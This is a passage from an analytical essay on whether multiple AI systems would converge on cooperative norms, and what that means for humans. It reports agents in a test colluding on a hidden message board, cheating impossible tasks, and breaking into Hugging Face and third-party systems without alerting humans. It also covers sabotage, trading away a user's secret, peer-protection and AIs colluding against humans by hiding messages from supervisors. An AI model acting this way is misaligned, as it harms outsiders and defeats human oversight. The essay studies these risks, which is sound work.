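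This could simply mean that the models write better descriptions. So Laurito and colleagues had human research assistants make the same choices without knowing who had written what, and counted only the difference between the models' and the humans' preferences as bias. For example, if models chose the machine-written description 75% of the time and humans chose it 60%, the bias would be 15 percentage points. The models favoured machine-written text more than the humans did, and the researchers warn that this could amount to discrimination against humans in an economy where AIs make many of the choices.

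Suppose AI shopping agents make 100 purchases from two equally good sellers, and choose the one with machine-written descriptions 60 times. The other seller makes 40 sales instead of 50, which is a serious loss, but they could avoid it by asking a model to rewrite their descriptions. So the bias would mostly hurt people who couldn't use AI or didn't want to.

Models' preference for machine-written text also doesn't seem to come from loyalty. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) compares the model that wrote each text with the model that chose it, and finds that models share a taste for machine-written text but have no detectable extra preference for their own. An earlier study by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng did find that models rated their own writing more highly, so the question isn't settled. Similar training could easily explain a shared taste, and a model can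 have that taste without caring about other models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI agents cooperating at an outsider's expense occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what followed. The study was done for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

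About 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, so they looked for ways to pass by cheating. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents gained access to private records and software at Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also got into systems belonging to a customer of the computing company Modal Labs and a user's account on another service. None of these parties was involved in the test. The agents were also wrong about how they were being scored, and were trying to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't running.

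The agents cooperated well with one another. They divided up the work, labelled shared resources with an owner, and used words such as "hold" and "veto" to stop one another from interfering. Agents that were about to finish passed on their notes, and some apologized to the board after setting off false alarms. When impersonation became a concern, several started signing their messages. Wijk and colleagues noticed hardly any free riding and only a few explicit trades. Coordination sometimes failed, as when an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

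David Rein, a METR employee who didn't work on the investigation, called this a "complex mini-society of AIs," according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The society had some of the norms that the convergence argument predicts. Those norms protected each agent's projects from the other agents, but hundreds of agents helped harm an outside company.

Wijk and colleagues are cautious about the details. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so it may have made the agents look kinder or better organized than they were.

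### Agents that gave up their own chances

Besides sharing information, some agents ran experiments to learn something that could help the others, even though the experiments would probably make them fail their own tasks. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little time left, and sometimes pressed them hard.

One agent had a lot of time left and worried that volunteering would waste its chance. It eventually agreed after others urged it to, reasoning that its chance was probably close to zero anyway. Another promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it to keep its commitment because the result could help hundreds of agents. The agent seems to have run the experiment, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm this.

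Many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they thought they were giving up very little. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. On average, the group gains 0.3 passes and the agent loses 0.02. A purely selfish agent would refuse, but one that cared about each of the others a fifteenth as much as about itself would volunteer. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment still had a real chance of passing. It compared the benefit to the group with the risk to itself, and dropped out.

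The sacrifices are therefore evidence that the agents had some disposition to help other agents, but not that it was strong. They are also hard to explain as calculated cooperation. A commenter on the online essay *Self-sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* objects that the agents could not hold one another to an agreement and had no reason to expect to meet again. A self-interested agent would stop cooperating when its run was about to end, as in the last round of a repeated game.

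Repeated-game theory does help explain how the agents treated Hugging Face. The company could do little to them beyond locking them out, and their runs would soon end anyway. An agent that owned property, could be sued and needed trading partners next year would have had much more to lose. The incident doesn't show what such agents would do, but the threat of lawsuits and lost trade would protect a company better than it would protect the villagers downstream from the chip factory, who can't sue and have nothing to sell.

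### Why the agents helped one another

About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies reason alike, so they can understand and predict one another more easily. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. The case is therefore closer to one of Shulman's superorganisms than to a society of AIs with different origins and goals.

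The agents also had little to compete over. Many needed the same trick, and one agent's success didn't prevent another's. Sharing a discovery with hundreds of others took almost nothing away from the agent that made it. But this can't be the whole explanation. *Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi agent*, an online essay about the incident, cites Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, as saying that some agents kept helping after they had solved their own tasks legitimately.

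The same essay argues that the sacrifices came from training in which agents shared a reward. Suppose five agents each receive the group's total score, and one can give up a 30% chance of success to raise the other four's chances by 10 percentage points each. The group gains 0.4 expected successes and loses 0.3, a net gain of 0.1, so training would reinforce the sacrifice. With separate rewards, the agent would lose 0.3. The essay quotes OpenAI's report, which attributed the beginnings of this unsanctioned collaboration to "generalization from multi-agent training." OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the agents shared rewards, so that part of the essay's explanation is a guess.

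A reply to the essay suggests that the agents had merely learned to follow instructions from other agents. If so, they should have made sacrifices when a recruiter pressed them, whether or not the group would benefit. Some did give in to pressure, but others volunteered before anyone asked, so both explanations may be partly right. A sociologist at Tel Aviv University, in i24NEWS's *هل يضحي الذكاء الاصطناعي بنفسه؟*, adds that the agents may have learned solidarity from human writing. All of these explanations trace the agents' behavior to human text or a company's training, so none requires the agents to have developed their concern for one another by living together.

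They could also explain why the agents' concern didn't extend beyond their group. If training rewards agents for helping teammates, it gives them no reason to help a company outside the team.

### When the user is the outsider

Agents whose tasks conflict don't always cooperate so readily. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic described giving groups of its Claude agents incompatible instructions for the same software project. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly settled these conflicts by force, including sabotage. The newer Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of cases.

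In some of these cases, three agents held a tournament and agreed beforehand that the losers would give way. This resembles the liberal norm of settling disputes by rules. But the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. The users might have preferred a tournament to endless sabotage, but nobody had consulted them. In several cases, an agent also proposed a scoring rule that looked neutral but gave that agent an advantage.

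Agents may also trade away something that belongs to their user. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the company AE Studio in which agents had to repair software while keeping a password-like token secret. A group of other agents offered them the solution in return for the token. The agents gave it up in 15% of 181 trials, compared with 2% when they used an ordinary forum. One capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol, refused in all 50 of its trials.

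### Agents that held back

A few agents showed some regard for outsiders during the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete the company's machines.

In the clearest case of one agent restraining another, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this might be manipulative and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as an improper approach to a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The board's rules could therefore protect an outsider when a member chose to use them that way. But the agent that vetoed the email had apparently also found the first way into Hugging Face, so its objections to deceiving a person did not extend to breaking into a company.

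Such cases were rare. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical, but they nearly always continued. One set aside its doubts because its peers were taking part: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human, though Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one. One agent that came across an exposed key called for urgent containment, but only on the message board.

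Agents might fail to report one another even when that is their job. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) covers a study in which models protected other models. Critics suggest that the models may have recognized the situation as a simulation. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, said that the study uses the term "peer-preservation" to describe what the models did, not to claim that loyalty motivated them. If someone relied on one AI to report another's misconduct, whether it made the report would matter more than its motive.

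## Whether a cooperative AI society would be a good one

People who accept the convergence claim could still disagree about whether the resulting society would be good, because they differ on what makes a future good.

### Three moral views

Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) explains what three moral views imply about a civilization of AIs that don't share human preferences.

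Total utilitarians judge a future by adding up the wellbeing of everyone in it. Some think wellbeing is conscious happiness and others think it is satisfied preferences, but neither group has a reason to favour human preferences. Barnett sees no great moral difference between a man's wish for a luxury watch and an AI's wish for another paperclip. Both wishes look arbitrary to an outsider, but fulfilling them could make the man and the AI happy. He concludes that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to rank an unaligned AI civilization below a human one.

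Cooperation would make such a civilization better on this view, because AIs that trade get more of what they want than AIs that fight. But if only happiness counts, the AIs also have to be conscious. Barnett thinks they could well be. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious, consciousness probably evolved more than once, so it may not be rare or special.

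This argument has the same form as the convergence claim and is open to a similar objection. Octopuses and humans both have bodies to feed and protect, but AIs may face different pressures. One commenter adds that people who think of intelligence as skill at achieving goals often regard consciousness as something separate that a very capable AI could lack.

Barnett points out that a utilitarian doesn't need to be certain that the AIs are conscious. If there is a 70% chance that they are, and a conscious AI civilization would contain twice as much happiness as a human one, then the AI civilization's expected happiness would be 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times the human total.

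People who value the human species for its own sake would instead regard its replacement by AIs as a disaster, however happy and peaceful the AIs were. Barnett rejects this view because it favours one species over others. People who care mainly about those alive today would also object to a violent replacement, but because it would kill people, not because it would end the species. On both views, good relations among the AIs matter only if they affect humans. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to pursue their aims through jobs and legal rights, which could make people alive today better off, though perhaps not those with nothing to offer.

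These three views aren't the only possible ones. Someone might think it wrong to take control of a society without its consent, and so object to an AI takeover even if everyone ended up happier.

### Value created on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt replied that Barnett's analysis of total utilitarianism mostly missed the point. He expects nearly all the value in the future to come from agents deliberately trying to create it, and very little as a by-product of economic activity.

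He reasons that computing power could produce far more wellbeing if someone used it for that purpose. Suppose a civilization has 1,000 units of computing power. When AIs use it to run factories, each unit produces 0.001 units of happiness, because the AIs slightly enjoy their work. When someone uses it to create the happiest possible lives, each unit produces 1 unit of happiness. If 99% goes to factories and 1% to happy lives, the factories produce about 1 unit of happiness and the happy lives produce 10. A small minority that cares about happiness could therefore produce more of it than everyone else combined.

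Barnett answered that selfish agents can also use their resources to make themselves intensely happy, and that their happiness counts as much as anyone's. Greenblatt thought selfish agents would create far too few happy beings, since they gain nothing from the happiness of others. He also doubted that current training methods would produce AIs that care about their own experiences. He thought the AIs would more likely want particular outcomes in the world.

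Greenblatt is probably right that deliberate effort would produce much more value. But this favours humans only if they are more likely than AIs to aim at the right things. He expects thoughtful humans to end up with moral views fairly close to his own, and AIs to end up with odd, specific values that leave out some of what he cares about. He didn't set out his reasons in detail.

Another commenter offered a simple model that supports him. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, humans hold 1,000 of them, and each of those sets gets an equal share of the resources. Yours is one of the 1,000, so it gets a thousandth of the resources. If AIs instead hold 1,000 sets picked at random from the million, yours has only a one in a thousand chance of being among them, so its expected share is a millionth.

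The result depends heavily on the random picking. AIs that learned from human writing would be much more likely to hold values that some humans hold, and Barnett relies on this. He adds that few humans are utilitarians anyway. When people deliberately create conscious beings other than their own children, they usually do so to use them, as farmers do with chickens.

Evidence about what people do with great wealth is not encouraging either. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, the world's billionaires give away around $50 billion a year. That is about 6% of the $800 billion or so that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would earn each year at a 5% return. Greenblatt, however, thinks the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they claim is altruism, and expects this to increase.

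Humans may also disagree with one another more than Greenblatt expects. In an essay on how fragile value is, Carlsmith asks why people worry that an AI with slightly wrong values would create a worthless future if it had enough power, but don't worry about the same thing between humans. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure might get on well today, because both want to cure diseases and reduce poverty. But if each could fill a galaxy with the best possible experience, each might think the other's galaxy was nearly worthless. Carlsmith still thinks many humans would do much better than a paperclip maximizer.

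MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that what humans have in common is enough to lead them all to the same precise view of what is best. They think that if humans do converge, it will be because something draws very different minds to the same view, such as unusually strong arguments for it, and that many AIs might then converge on it too. They therefore find it less plausible that humans would come to agree with one another while AIs would not, which is roughly what Greenblatt expects.

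### Children or corporations

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" starts from a common feeling that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, much as parents can be happy for children whose lives are nothing like their own. Christiano thought it was just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations we create. Optimists imagine AIs spreading through the universe and making some strange new kind of art, but he found it equally realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo doing the same to maximize some strange new kind of profit.

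Barnett quotes this passage and disagrees with it, partly because he expects AIs to learn human ideas about what is valuable. He also notes that an AI that maximized PepsiCo's profits could still be conscious and enjoy its success. But Christiano thought an AI's preferences mattered far more than its experiences, because its preferences would determine what it did with everything it controlled. He doubted that an AI with the wrong goals would produce much of value by accident, even if some of the things it made were conscious.

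He did think some unaligned AIs might be good successors, meaning we could be content for them to inherit the future. To find one, he imagined simulating the Earth and rerunning evolution until it produced a civilization slightly less advanced than ours. We would then tell the simulation's inhabitants about the real world and give them control of the real world. He didn't consider this a realistic plan. The idea appealed to him partly because it followed a version of the golden rule, since we might want another civilization to do the same for simulated people like us.

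The inhabitants would have evolved and lived together, so they resemble the AIs in Millidge's argument much more than an automated PepsiCo does. But Christiano would first test extensively whether they were nice, and let them take over only if they passed. These tests would be unnecessary if competition and social life reliably produced good values. According to one reply, being nice to everybody wouldn't be enough either, because giving control to a civilization that would hand its own future to anyone would be like giving it to a civilization picked at random.

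*Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI*, a later discussion of the essay, notes that Christiano still preferred aligned AI. It also distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral consideration from whether it would be good for that AI to shape the future. Cows, for example, deserve moral consideration because they can suffer, but hardly anyone would want them to shape the future.

### A society with nobody to benefit

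PepsiCo benefits the people who drink its products, work for it and own its shares. Suppose all these people were gone and only automated companies remained. A mining company sells ore to a steelmaker, the steelmaker sells steel to a robot builder, and the robot builder sells digging machines to the mining company. They pay their bills on time to protect their reputations, and an arbitrator awards damages when a delivery is late. The economy doubles in size every year. If none of the software is conscious, nobody enjoys this growth.

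These companies have trust, contracts and reputation, and they might even have liberal norms. The steelmaker could respect the mining company's property and take no interest in how it spends its profits. Their society would look much like human commercial life, but without the people who make that life worthwhile. Cooperation helps agents achieve their goals but doesn't determine what those goals are.

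Even trade that benefits both sides can be worth a lot on one moral view and nothing on another. Suppose the solar AI's only final goal is to prove mathematical theorems, but it has run out of land for solar panels. The mosaic AI has plenty of desert but very little electricity. Without trading, they produce 10 theorems and 10 square metres of mosaic a day between them. If the mosaic AI lets the solar AI put panels on part of its desert in return for power, they produce 15 of each. The table shows what a day's production is worth on different views, if neither AI is conscious and each theorem or square metre counts as one unit.

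| What counts | Value before trade | Value after trade |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied preferences, whether or not anyone is conscious | 20 | 30 |
| Knowledge | 10 | 15 |
| Happiness | 0 | 0 |

The trade could also make things worse. Suppose the solar AI proves each theorem by running a small conscious program that suffers 2 units while it works. If only happiness and suffering count, a day's production would be worth −20 before the trade and −30 afterward. A reply to Christiano's essay gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Pain seems to have evolved because it helps guide behaviour, so an AI that didn't care about suffering might build workers that feel pain if that was the most efficient way to control them.

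Liberal norms might not help these workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people could design digital minds never to complain. There would then be no unrest to alert anyone if the workers were suffering.

### When trade gives everyone what they want

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value, and they doubt that a society would reach one by accident. A society that wasn't aiming for one would probably still produce some good things as a means to other ends, since almost any ambitious agent needs knowledge and impressive engineering. But a society that valued those things for their own sake would usually produce more of them, just as someone who loves books usually ends up with more of them than someone who only finds it useful to be well read.

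They are more hopeful about societies in which a minority aims at what is best and can trade with everyone else. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, and a small group of total utilitarians wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even though the utilitarians began with little power. Similarly, a few AIs that cared about digital workers could pay the others to treat them better, if this was cheap.

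Trade can also help when groups want the same resources. If one group wants the future to contain bliss and another wants wisdom, they could create beings that are both blissful and wise. But such combinations aren't always possible. People who worship different gods may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with an environmentalist, because there may be no way to worship both gods at once.

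The hardest cases involve agents that want the same resources and value each additional unit as much as the last. Suppose an AI with 1% of all resources wants to create happy minds, and the other AIs want paperclips and staples. The other AIs can use every galaxy as well as the first AI can, so they have no reason to trade one for anything less useful to them. The first AI will end up with about 1% of the resources, and the future will contain about 1% of the happiness that was possible.

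The result therefore depends on how many agents have such unlimited wants and what those wants are. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with these wants as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of the people competing for distant galaxies. Selfish wants can also be unlimited, as when someone wants to own more galaxies than a rival.

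The timing of a bargain also matters. Someone who mainly wants a comfortable life might agree today to give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for a guaranteed income. Once that person is very rich, they no longer need to bargain for comfort and may want the galaxies.

Liberal norms could make a large difference to how good an AI society is, even though they don't favour any particular aim. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that under majority rule, most people could ban something they consider pointless even if a minority values it very highly. A tolerant AI society would leave the minority alone and let its members trade. They also warn that if only a few agents hold power, it is less likely that any of them will support the right moral view.

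Overall, MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5% to 10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%. These are personal judgments, but they suggest that someone can hope for a lot from trade and reflection and still expect to lose most of the possible value.

### Threats

An AI that cares about others gives its rivals a way to threaten it. Suppose one AI hates animal suffering and another is indifferent to it. The indifferent AI could threaten to torture millions of animals unless the other hands over half of its resources. If the caring AI refuses, the animals may suffer. If it complies, it loses resources it could have used to do good. Either way, it would prefer that the other AI had never existed.

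AIs that are good at making binding agreements might be equally good at making binding threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that superintelligent AI will allow contracts nobody can break, which would make many more trades possible. But the same technology could let an AI prove that it will carry out a threat even after doing so has become pointless.

On some moral views, even a few such acts could outweigh a great deal of good. Let x be the share of resources that agents spend on carrying out threats, and suppose each unit spent this way does k times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If agents spend everything else well, the total value of the future is proportional to

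(1 − x) − kx,

which falls to zero when x = 1/(1 + k). If good and bad count equally, agents would have to spend half of all resources on carrying out threats to cancel out the good. If k is 5, they would have to spend about 17%, and if k is 99, only 1%. People who give much more weight to suffering than to happiness might therefore consider a society of trading AIs worse than an empty universe, even if nearly all of its dealings were peaceful.

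MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in depth. Little public writing on threats exists, partly because researchers worry that publicity could make them more likely. They add that agents with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

A law against threats would help, and most AIs would have some reason to support it. Even a paperclip maximizer could be extorted by a rival that threatened to melt its paperclips. But according to the Forethought essay, some groups would probably not accept such a law or keep to it. An AI that could gain more by threatening others than it could lose from their threats would have a selfish reason to oppose the law.

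## What follows for one AI power or many

If people can influence how many AI powers there will be, their view of the convergence claim should affect the number they aim for. But it matters less than one might expect, because the choice also depends on how much they value a society of AIs that leaves humans out.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a government can either put all advanced AI development into one central project or let many developers build many AIs. A future in which people flourish scores 1, and a worthless future scores 0. All the probabilities below are invented, only to show how the answer depends on them.

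The central project has a chance a = 0.4 of building an AI that does what people want. If it fails, an unaligned singleton takes over and the future is worth 0. In the multipolar world, the AIs become cooperative with chance c = 0.5, and otherwise that future is also worth 0. If they do become cooperative, their norms cover humans with chance h = 0.3, which gives a future worth 1. If the norms leave humans out, the future is worth w. The multipolar world is therefore worth

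c(h + (1 − h)w).

If w is 0, this comes to 0.15, and the central project is much better. If w is 0.8, it comes to 0.43, and the multipolar world is slightly better. The two are equal when w is about 0.71. Two people could agree on every probability and still make opposite choices if one thinks a society of AIs without humans would be worthless and the other thinks it would be nearly as good as a human one.

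The table shows what the multipolar world is worth for different values of c and w. The central project is worth 0.40 throughout.

| Chance that the AIs cooperate (c) | w = 0 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

The column where w is 0 applies to someone who cares only about humans. Even if they became certain that AIs would cooperate, the multipolar world would be worth only 0.30, because the norms would probably not cover humans. With c at 0.5, h would have to be at least 0.8 to match the central project. Belief in convergence therefore gives people a reason to prefer many powers only if they also value the AIs' society for its own sake or expect its norms to include humans.

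The model's most serious omission is that many powers may collapse into one, either through one AI defeating the others or through a merger. If there is a 30% chance of a collapse that makes the future worthless, the multipolar world with w at 0.8 is worth 0.30 instead of 0.43. A chance of about 7% is enough to make it worth less than the central project.

Central control may also fall to a small group that seizes power, and an AI that does exactly what that group wants would do little good for everyone else. If there is a 30% chance of this and the result is worth 0, the central project is worth only 0.28. With both corrections, the two options are nearly equal when w is 0.8.

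The model also equates one project with one power, but the two can differ. A single project could supply AIs to thousands of independent companies, while one of many competing projects could get far enough ahead to rule the rest.

### Keeping markets and democracy

In "Liberalism Forever" (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue for keeping power divided through markets and democratic government, and for including AIs in both. They think people should choose institutions instead of trying to decide now what the best distant future would be. Elections let voters remove bad rulers even if nobody knew beforehand which policy was best. Markets reveal knowledge that people can't put into words, such as what they would give up for a shorter commute, so a central planner would lack it however well it could calculate.

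They compare two strategies. In the first, a small group with good morals tries to seize power, with a 20% chance of success. Success would achieve 50% of the best possible value, so the attempt is worth 10% on average. In the second, liberal institutions are certain to survive and achieve 45%. On these figures, the small group would need a better than 90% chance of success to justify the attempt.

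The comparison depends heavily on that certainty. If liberal institutions had only a 20% chance of surviving, they would be worth 9%, slightly less than the seizure of power. Goldstein and Salib address a related worry, that one set of values could become permanent. They point out that this would require an institution with unchallenged military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and they see no obvious path to one if liberal democracies develop AGI. People who expect AI to improve itself very quickly think a single project's lead could produce one.

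Goldstein and Salib's proposals for AI voters include:

- denying votes to AIs that only do what a particular person wants
- capping the share of votes that AIs can hold
- limiting how fast AIs can reproduce
- requiring new AIs to have randomly varied political views, or basic liberal values.

They would put many of these rules into constitutions so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them. The last proposal is for people to give AIs liberal values deliberately, so it doesn't rely on convergence.

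They also doubt that automation would free governments from depending on their citizens, as oil has largely done for Gulf rulers. If citizens owned the AIs, the government would depend on their taxes, and they could threaten to stop production. But ownership would protect them only while they could switch the AIs off. It would not help if AIs owned themselves, or if the police were AIs that sided with the government.

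Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, describes more exactly when exchange stops protecting people. Suppose people need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about them will give up at most the share of its output that it would lose without their cooperation. If that share is 30%, a bargain could give people the tenth they need. Once automated mines and factories reduce the share to 5%, exchange alone no longer can.

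Having many AIs doesn't remove this limit. Competition to hire people might raise their pay, but never above what their cooperation is worth. People can do better if they can still impose heavy losses on an AI that refuses to deal, but Mohseni expects those losses to shrink relative to what the AI can produce. If so, trade in a multipolar world would protect people only for a time, and afterward h would depend on whether the AIs cared about them.

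### A patchwork of norms

People can live together without converging on the same values, according to *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), by Leibo and others at Google DeepMind. The paper compares society to a patchwork quilt, in which each community has its own norms and shared practices hold the communities together. On this view, developers shouldn't look for one set of values to put into every AI. An AI in a hospital and one in a comedy club could follow quite different rules about what to say.

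Leibo and colleagues address the possible objection that this amounts to accepting any norms whatever by comparing communities to patches in a quilt, whose strength depends on the stitching, whatever the patterns. Communities can have very different rules, while researchers study the methods that let them coexist, such as ways of learning, adapting and settling conflicts. Less conflict also leaves more resources for new ideas.

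A patchwork of communities with different norms is a more modest goal than convergence on liberal values, and probably an easier one. It would fit the experiments in which different models developed different norms. But it needs rules about who gets a place in the patchwork, since the villagers might not get one, and about who can leave a community. A community of AIs might also treat its own members badly, which liberal norms would forbid but rules for keeping peace between communities might not.

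### Competition for the user's trust

Many powers could also help people if AIs with different goals had to compete for their trust. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who asks several AI models for advice when none of them wants quite what she wants. Their main assumption is that her goal is close to a weighted average of the models' goals. (In mathematical terms, it lies in or near their convex hull.)

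They give the example of a doctor whose AI models come from rival drug companies. Suppose drug A gives a patient 6 units of health and drug B gives 8. Each model scores a drug by its health benefit, plus 3 units if its own company makes the drug. Company A's model then scores the drugs 9 and 8, while company B's scores them 6 and 11. The average scores are 7.5 and 9.5, so the biases cancel out and leave the true difference of 2 units. The second model also has a reason to reveal facts that the first has a reason to hide.

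Collina and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the doctor can do as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model. One version of the result applies if she consults all the models and an aligned model could have led her to the best choice. In another version, she tests all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best, and the result requires no further assumption about what she and the models know.

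The averaging assumption is hard to meet because a bias that all the models share never cancels out. If every company profits when doctors prescribe more drugs, all the models will be biased towards prescribing something rather than nothing, and so will any weighted average of them. Collina and colleagues tested the assumption by treating one prompt as the human's goal and 100 rewordings of it as imperfect AIs. When these judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best weighted combination was substantially closer to the human's judgments than any single AI was. But rewordings of one prompt will tend to err in different directions, while real models may share the same errors, as their common bias towards machine-written text suggests.

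*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many users who want different things, and finds that the outcome depends on whether companies can tailor a model to each user. If they can, competition can still give everyone results comparable to those from an aligned model, under a fairly weak condition. If each company has to offer everyone the same model, that condition is no longer enough, and the companies may settle into an equilibrium in which their models give users no useful information.

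Other evidence on competition is less encouraging. El and Zou trained language models to win over customers, voters and social media audiences, and found that success came with more misaligned behaviour, even when the models were told to stay truthful. The two results are compatible. Collina and colleagues find that competition helps users, but they assume that those users know how each model will behave or can test how well it serves them. An audience that can't judge the advice it gets may reward whatever sounds best.

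At best, these results apply only to advice, where the user makes the final decision and a model can affect the outcome only by influencing her. An AI that can act without her permission doesn't need her trust, and the villagers aren't its customers.

### Failures with no single culprit

Andrew Critch has argued that a world of many AIs could go badly even if each one did more or less what its owners asked. In his story of a "production web", companies automate their management because automated firms negotiate and build faster. These firms increasingly trade with one another, until their network can keep mining, construction and manufacturing going on its own. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

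In the story, each board lets its automated chief executive act faster because rival boards have done so, though all the boards would prefer to slow down. Critch calls this a failure of bargaining between companies. No AI has to rebel for it to happen, and he thinks aligning each AI with its owner would not prevent it.

One critic asked how the shareholders' interests could disappear if every AI was trying to serve them. The critic argued that an aligned chief executive would surely warn the board that people were running out of oxygen, and would spend money on securing more. Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. If each of a million successive steps preserved 99.99% of what people wanted, almost nothing would be left. That is true if the errors build up, but aligned AIs might notice and correct them. The critic also thought that competitors would lose very little by continuing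 to serve human values. Critch agreed about the long run, but expected the disadvantage to be larger early on, when AI firms were expanding fastest.

This dispute affects what people should work on. If the critic is right, making each AI serve its user well would solve most of the problem, since such AIs could help their users reach agreements. If Critch is right, companies and governments also need ways to slow down together.

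### Would rival AIs gang up on humans?

Some people hope to stay safe by playing misaligned AIs off against each other, for example by paying one to report on another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against this plan. AIs with different goals have no loyalty to each other, but they might still agree to share what humans own. They could verify each other's code, hide messages from human supervisors in ordinary text, or predict each other because good reasoners think alike.

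The essay's main argument, which doesn't depend on any of these abilities, is that powerful parties can exploit weaker ones together because they communicate with each other faster and more often. For example, a tribe might try to set two rival colonial powers against each other by offering to help one of them. But the tribe meets each power only occasionally, while the two powers talk constantly. They can use the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip or improve on it, and they finally make a deal that leaves the tribe worse off. Similarly, a human could offer an AI two more paperclips for its loyalty while another AI was offering it a star system.

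A commenter objects that colonial powers mostly fought one another, and that some peoples did better than others by choosing the right allies. They also expect AIs that are partly aligned with humans to form a natural coalition around what they share. Another commenter points out that engineers can give each AI one task at a time and no memory of earlier tasks, which would leave it little chance to conspire.

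A plot also needs everyone to keep quiet. Suppose ten AIs are planning one, and each has a 10% chance of warning humans. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one AI warns humans is 65%. If the ten are copies that reason the same way, it may be only 10%. During the attack on Hugging Face, no agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human, and nearly all of the agents were copies of one model. Having many AIs therefore offers little protection unless they differ in ways that affect whom they side with.

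### One project or several

Governments can't directly choose whether AIs will have one ruler, but they can influence how many organizations build the most advanced systems. A single project would remove some of the pressure to neglect safety to beat rivals, and it would leave fewer chances for disaster. If each of five projects had an independent 10% chance of producing an AI that could destroy civilization by itself, the overall chance would be about 41%. This argument is strong if attack is much easier than defence, but if the other AIs could contain a dangerous one, having several would be safer.

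Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers these effects for the United States and its allies and finds several of them unclear. A single project could combine the West's computing power and gain a larger lead over China, which might let it slow down at a critical point. But China might respond by combining its own projects and trying harder to steal the technology. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend but would be a more attractive target. Competing companies may neglect safety, but they also have reasons to expose each other's faults.

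The number of AI projects most clearly affects the concentration of power. A single project would have no rival with the expertise to notice if someone had built secret loyalties into its AIs. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public and would probably work more closely with the government. Designers could add checks and balances, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough. Forethought therefore concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralizing would probably be a mistake. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided post about the dangers of a single project, concedes that many projects might find it harder to coordinate on safety.

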